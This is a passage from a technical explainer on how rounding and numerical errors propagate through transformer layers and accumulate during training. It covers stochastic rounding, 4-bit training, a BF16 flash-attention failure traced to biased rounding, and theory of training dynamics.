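In another repair, Delisle and Tan subtract the component along the dominant direction from the hidden state, train the autoencoder on what remains and add the exact component back. In the affected models, the share of top-ranked features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

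Even the largest of these improvements leaves about 22% of the remaining variance in Qwen-2.5-7B unexplained. In DINOv2, a vision model with a similarly dominant direction, the unexplained share was 34.3% before separating the direction and 33.3% after. Separating the direction corrects the measurement in both cases, but most of the reconstruction error has other causes.

The same idea would work for error propagation, with one number for the error along the dominant direction and another for the rest. Approximate message passing required such an extra number when its matrix had a nonzero mean. In a transformer, however, error along the dominant direction spreads to the rest. A channel with a value of 400 largely determines the length by which normalization divides the hidden state, so a 10% error in that channel changes all the others by about 10%. The error can also change how strongly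 other tokens attend to the affected token.

Engineers can also rotate the hidden states before rounding them. They first move the learned weights of the normalization into the next weight matrix. If they then multiply the hidden state by a rotation matrix and the next weight matrix by the rotation's inverse, the network computes the same function. A suitable rotation spreads an entry of 400 over 2,048 channels, adding 8.8 or −8.8 to each. The largest entry is then about 12, and the rounding steps can be about 30 times smaller.

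This makes new rounding errors smaller and more like independent noise, but it doesn't help with existing errors. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so an inherited error keeps its relative size and its alignment with the dominant direction. That direction also keeps its share of the variance, so the overall noise-to-signal ratio can still be small when the error in the other directions is large relative to their signal.

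## How errors accumulate during training

In a finished network, an error can travel only through the layers, but during training it can also carry over from one step to the next. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so an error in step 100 changes the starting point of every later step, and whatever remains of it when training ends stays in the final weights.

Training also changes how the layers respond to errors. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found that training made each layer of the Pythia language models stretch small disturbances more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretched became less aligned. Blocks also come to counteract each other during pretraining.

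### The error recursion near a minimum

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient of the loss, multiplied by a learning rate $r$, from the weights. (In this section, $r$ is not the relative error.) Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\tfrac12 c\,w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $c$ is the curvature. The gradient is then $c\,w$, so each step multiplies $w$ by $1-rc$. If one run is exact and another makes a small error $\xi_t$ in every step, the difference $e_t$ between their weights obeys

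$$e_{t+1} = (1-rc)\,e_t + \xi_t.$$

This resembles the recursion for depth, with $(1-rc)^2$ as the gain and the variance of $\xi_t$ as the source error. If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the variance of $e_t$ settles at

$$\frac{s^2}{1-(1-rc)^2} = \frac{s^2}{rc\,(2-rc)}.$$

At $rc = 0.1$, this is about 5.3 times the variance from a single step. At $rc = 1$, each step removes the previous error, so only the newest one remains. At $rc = 1.9$, the variance is again about 5.3 times that of a single step, but the inherited error changes sign at each step.

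The error diverges when $rc$ is above 2. At $rc = 2.1$, it grows by 10% per step, or almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Errors also grow where the curvature is negative, such as near the top of a ridge in the loss. At $rc = -0.01$, an error grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps.

The recursion assumes that the curvature stays the same as the weights move. If the curvature decreases away from the minimum, a learning rate that is too large can cause oscillation instead of divergence. For example, the loss $\ln\cosh w$ has a curvature of 1 at its minimum and flattens out on both sides. With a learning rate of 2.5, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.89 and −0.89.

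Farid observed a related effect in a small transformer. The curvature in several directions was 5% to 14% above the threshold of $2/r$, but the curvature along the steps the optimizer took equaled $2/r$. Curvature above $2/r$ in some direction is therefore not enough to predict that a training run will diverge.

### Lost updates and stochastic rounding

Suppose a weight stored in BF16 is exactly 1.0. The next larger BF16 number is $1 + 1/128$, about 0.0078 away. If a training step adds 0.001, rounding to the nearest number returns the weight to 1.0, so the update is lost. After 500 such updates the weight should be 1.5, but it is still 1.0.

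Stochastic rounding moves the weight up to the next number with probability $0.001/0.0078 = 0.128$ and otherwise leaves it at 1.0, so the average change is exactly 0.001. After 500 updates the weight is 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

Stochastic rounding removes the bias of rounding to the nearest value but doubles the average mean squared error. If a number lies a fraction $p$ of the way from one storable value to the next, the mean squared error of stochastic rounding is $p(1-p)$ times the squared gap. Averaged over all positions, this is 1/6 of the squared gap, compared with 1/12 for rounding to the nearest value.

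Engineers can avoid most lost updates by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32, where the next number after 1.0 is only about 0.0000001 larger. This is standard in mixed-precision training, which does most of the other calculations with fewer bits. The gradients can still contain errors from those calculations, and these errors accumulate in the master copy.

### Why bias accumulates faster than noise

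An error with a constant mean $b$ per step shifts the weight by $b/(rc)$ in the long run. With $rc = 0.1$, a bias of 1 per step shifts the weight by 10, while independent errors of size 1 have a combined size of only 2.3. The difference is greater in flatter directions. At $rc = 0.001$, the bias shifts the weight by 1,000, and the independent errors have a combined size of 22.

If the loss is completely flat in some direction, no gradient corrects errors in the weights along it. The total error from a constant bias then grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total from independent errors typically grows with the square root of that number. If the bias per step is one hundredth the size of the noise, the two totals are about equal after 10,000 steps, and large training runs can take many more steps than that.

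Lowering the learning rate helps against noise but not against bias. If the errors are in the gradient, every step multiplies them by $r$ before they reach the weights. For small $rc$, independent gradient errors with variance $g^2$ then leave a variance of about $r g^2/(2c)$ in the weight, which shrinks as the learning rate falls. A constant gradient error $b$ moves the point at which training settles by $b/c$, whatever the learning rate. (Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient, which changes these formulas.)

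### A training failure traced to rounding

Rounding to the nearest representable number is usually nearly unbiased, but Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a well-known training failure to biased rounding errors. Users had reported for more than two years that training GPT-2 in BF16 with flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention, could proceed normally for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly exploded.

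Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a 12-layer GPT-2. They recorded the order of the training data in a failed run, then reused that order while changing one part of the calculation at a time. Training still failed when only layer 2 used flash attention, and replacing flash attention in that layer alone prevented the failure. Computing the attention output in FP32 for six of the layer's twelve heads also kept training stable.

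The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, uses the attention output to compute one number for each token. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the rounding error in this number for token $T$. The resulting error in the gradient of the query weights has the form

$$\alpha\sum_T \epsilon_T\,k_T^{\top}x_T,$$

where $x_T$ is the token's input to the layer, $k_T$ is an average of key vectors weighted by attention, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If the signs of $\epsilon_T$ were random, or if the matrices $k_T^{\top}x_T$ pointed in unrelated directions, most of the sum would cancel. But the matrices were similar for different tokens and training steps, and the errors $\epsilon_T$ were positive on balance. In the last 100 steps that the researchers examined before the failure, their running total stayed positive. The errors therefore kept pushing the weights in nearly the same direction, until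 the weights and activations became abnormally large.

The bias comes from the way attention adds up value vectors. Before normalizing, softmax gives the highest-scoring token a weight of exactly 1, so if two tokens tie for the highest score, the algorithm adds their BF16 values unscaled. When these values have the same sign and similar size, their sum either fits into BF16 or lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. In the affected channels most values were negative, so the small contributions of other tokens tended to push the halfway sums further below zero, and sums pushed this way always rounded in the negative direction.

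In one example, a sum of −4.70399 became −4.71875, an error of nearly half the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers. If half of all sums are halfway cases and the small contributions are negligible, the average error is a quarter of a gap, always with the same sign. The gradients in these channels were also negative, which made $\epsilon_T$ positive.

To test the explanation, Qiu and Yao changed softmax so that, when several scores tie, it subtracts a larger number before exponentiating, so no weight is exactly 1. The change does not affect the result in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it allowed the small GPT-2 to train for 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers, and a medium-sized one for 100,000 steps, without an explosion.

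This is strong evidence that the suspected rounding caused the failure, because the intervention targets only that rounding. It doesn't establish how common such failures are, since the analysis started from one failure in one family of models. But it shows how a calculation that assumes independent rounding errors can fail badly. Here the errors depended on the hidden states, which were similar to each other.

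### Training with 4-bit numbers

Training can work with 4-bit numbers, even though their rounding errors are far larger than those of BF16. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 4-bit numbers for most of its matrix multiplications. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which process text recurrently. NVIDIA also trained the same model in FP8 for comparison.

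The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when the learning rate was falling. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model. Its average on coding tasks was 56.67%, compared with 59.52%, though NVIDIA suspects that this gap is partly noise in the evaluation.

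The run kept about 16% of the linear layers, mostly those at the end of the network, in BF16 instead of 4-bit precision. The attention calculations and normalization layers stayed in BF16 or higher precision, and the master weights were in FP32. When NVIDIA used 4-bit numbers in every linear layer, training diverged.

Stochastic rounding was essential, but only for gradients. In an experiment that started from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens and removed one technique at a time, the loss became worse without stochastic rounding of the gradients. Using it in the forward pass was harmful because it increased the rounding error. A likely reason is that the loss already includes errors from the forward pass, so training can adapt to them, but nothing in the loss corrects a biased gradient.

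A mismatch between the forward and backward passes can also bias the gradients. NVFP4 scales numbers in groups, and the backward pass groups a weight matrix by columns instead of rows. The same weight can then round to two different values, so the backward pass computes the gradient of a slightly different network. NVIDIA gave each 16 by 16 block of weights a single scale, which made the rounded weights identical in both passes and improved the loss.

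The gap may widen at the end because noise shrinks while bias does not. As the learning rate falls, the random part of the error decreases in both models, but the bias from 4-bit calculation remains. Switching to BF16 for this last phase reduced the gap, which is consistent with this explanation. The explanation is tentative, though, because NVIDIA did not separate the two kinds of error.

The loss also depends on the number format. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% higher than with BF16 for NVFP4 and 2.5% higher for MXFP4, which has groups twice as large and coarser scales. MXFP4 needed 36% more training data to match NVFP4's loss.

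### Telling rounding errors from software bugs

A programming error in training code can also add a small, systematic error to every step. Large models train on many chips at once, and a mistake in how the chips divide the work may not cause a crash. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the loss was only 3% off after 4,000 steps. Comparing every hidden state and gradient with those from a trusted program on a single chip can reveal such a bug sooner. But even correct programs give slightly different results, because they add numbers in a different order, so the comparison requires knowing how large a difference to expect.

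Jiang and colleagues estimate this layer by layer. They run the trusted program twice, adding a random disturbance about as large as a rounding error to the input of the second run. They then set each layer's threshold from the relative difference between the two runs at that layer.

A theorem supports the method. If each layer adds a rounding error of relative size $\varepsilon$ and barely amplifies the inherited one, the expected relative error after $L$ layers is at most of order $L\varepsilon$. For the gradient of the weights in layer $\ell$, the bound is of order

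$$C^{\,L+1-\ell}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is a limit on the amplification per layer in the backward pass. With $C = 1.01$, an error that passes back through 128 layers grows about 3.6-fold.

The assumption about amplification is plausible for a network at the start of training. Jiang and colleagues prove that a newly initialized transformer layer with hidden states of dimension $d$ multiplies an error by at most $1 + O(1/\sqrt d)$ with high probability. But this factor can compound across layers. If it is exactly $1 + 1/\sqrt d$ and $d$ is 4,096, an error can grow 7.3-fold over 128 layers. The estimate of $L\varepsilon$ is therefore reliable only if the depth is not much larger than $\sqrt d$.

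In tests on a 128-layer GPT model in BF16, the relative error grew gradually with depth and stayed within a small multiple of the rounding unit. A correct program running on several chips produced errors of similar size. Bugs caused errors around 100 times the rounding unit, which in BF16 is a substantial fraction of the signal. A bug that affected only the table of token vectors caused the largest error in the first few layers and smaller errors in later ones, so a check of the final output would have been less sensitive to it than a check near the source.

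To locate a bug, *TTrace* overwrites the input of every module with the same values in both programs, which leaves only each module's source error. The method detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in NVIDIA's training software. For the bug that took 4,000 steps to affect the loss by 3%, it needed 54 seconds instead of 6 hours and 40 minutes.

These results show that a short measurement can predict rounding error well enough to set an alarm. But they apply to a single training step, and the theorem assumes random initial weights. They don't predict how small differences between two correct programs develop over thousands of steps.

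### How far a tiny disturbance carries

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated that question by training pairs of networks under identical conditions, with the same data in the same order and no randomness from hardware. At a chosen point in training, they disturbed the weights of one copy. After training, they averaged the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each average. A rise in loss between the two networks is called a barrier, and it means that training has led them to different valleys of the loss.

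In a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial weight scale still had an effect. Using wider, shallower networks and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable, but did not eliminate the early sensitivity.

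The recursion near a minimum does not describe this behaviour well. Where it predicts growth, the distance between the two networks should increase exponentially and be proportional to the initial disturbance. In the experiments, the growth was not exponential over the course of training, and disturbances of very different sizes led to almost the same distance. Exponential growth that quickly levels off could produce these similar distances, so the experiments don't rule out exponential growth in the first few steps.

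Other researchers do report exponential growth. They measure it with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of a tiny difference increases. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) shows in a toy model that gradient descent can become chaotic at large learning rates, and includes measurements on a network with only 83 parameters. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports positive exponents over a range of learning rates, averaged over 50 starting points with five disturbed copies each. These networks trained on the full dataset at every step, so the results may not carry over to larger models that train on small batches.

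For language models, Kwok and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns a new task. More pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. On two of five language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. The distance between the weights was also a poor predictor of barrier height, although the two were closely related in the image classifiers.

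Two training runs can end in different valleys of the loss landscape, separated by a barrier, and still reach similar accuracy. In the same way, a quantized model can answer many questions differently from the original without losing benchmark performance. The accumulated distance between runs is therefore a poor substitute for the loss when predicting whether training succeeds.

Large initial differences can also stop affecting accuracy. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, multiplied the initial weights of a nine-layer image classifier by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, the final test accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 58.6%, although every version fitted the training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes over the data) instead of 300 barely changed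 this spread. The spread was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, and it disappeared with a well-tuned version of gradient descent that included weight decay.

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In the recursion, a decay strength of $\lambda$ changes the factor $1-rc$ to $1-r(c+\lambda)$. Without weight decay, an early difference along a flat direction, where $c=0$, never shrinks. With $r$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.01, it shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 10,000 steps. This agrees with Das and colleagues' finding that the sum of the learning rates multiplied by $\lambda$ predicts forgetting better than the number of epochs. Their finding does not show that the runs arrive at the same weights, since Das and colleagues compared accuracy and the overall size of the weights.

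### What theory can track exactly

A full theory of error during training must account for the changing weights as well as the hidden states. Dynamical mean-field theory does this for very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, the neurons of a layer behave like independent draws even while they learn, as in random-network theory. The theory uses two kinds of averages for every pair of training steps: the correlation, which measures how similar a neuron's values are at the two steps, and the response, which measures how much a small change at the earlier step affects the value at the later one.

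The response, which measures how much a push to a weight still affects that weight at later steps, matters most for errors. In the linear recursion near a minimum, a fraction $(1-rc)^k$ of the push remains after $k$ further steps. At $rc = 0.1$, 12% remains after 20 steps. In the full theory, the response also depends on how the rest of the network reacts to the push.

Tracking pairs of steps takes a lot of computation, since a run of 1,000 steps has about half a million pairs. The tracking is necessary because gradient descent reuses the same data and weights, so earlier results affect later ones in several ways. Approximate message passing needs only one number per step because its Onsager term cancels the effects of this reuse.

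According to *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025), dynamical mean-field theory has captured some qualitative trends in how well networks perform on new data. Mathematicians have proved some of its predictions for two-layer networks that train one layer at a time. These results are still far from a quantitative prediction for a deep transformer.

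Han and Imaizumi prove a state evolution for ordinary gradient descent in networks with any fixed number of layers and any fixed width. Instead of the width, the number of training examples $m$ and the input dimension $n$ go to infinity in a constant ratio. The entries of each input must be independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and thin tails, but they need not be Gaussian. The correct output must depend on the input $x$ through a single direction $\mu$:

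$$y = \varphi(\langle x,\mu\rangle) + \text{noise}.$$

The function $\varphi$ can be unknown to the person who trains the network.

For each training step, the theory predicts the distribution of the first-layer weights, the values of the deeper weights, and the errors on training data and new data. The first-layer weights keep a random part that follows a Gaussian distribution. Each neuron has one first-layer weight per input dimension, so the number of examples per weight stays constant and the randomness of the data does not average out. The deeper matrices have a fixed number of entries, and their gradients average over all $m$ examples, so in the limit these weights follow a single predictable path from any given starting point.

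The theory also shows how the initial weights affect the learned function during training. At every step, this function depends on the input only through a few projections, plus Gaussian noise. The projection directions combine the true direction $\mu$ with the initial first-layer weights, and the recursion gives the proportions. For this simplified problem, one can therefore calculate the influence of initialization, which Das and colleagues had to measure.

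In this setting, the recursion has been proven to match actual training at any fixed step as the dataset and input dimension grow. The theorem does not by itself cover a run whose number of steps grows with them. Its conditions on the data are more restrictive, because neighbouring pixels and words are correlated. It also covers only feed-forward networks without attention.

Han and Imaizumi write that their results extend easily to gradient descent with added noise. Such an extension could describe independent, unbiased errors like those from stochastic rounding, but not the flash attention failure, where the sign of each rounding error depended on the hidden states and the errors kept pushing the weights in the same direction.
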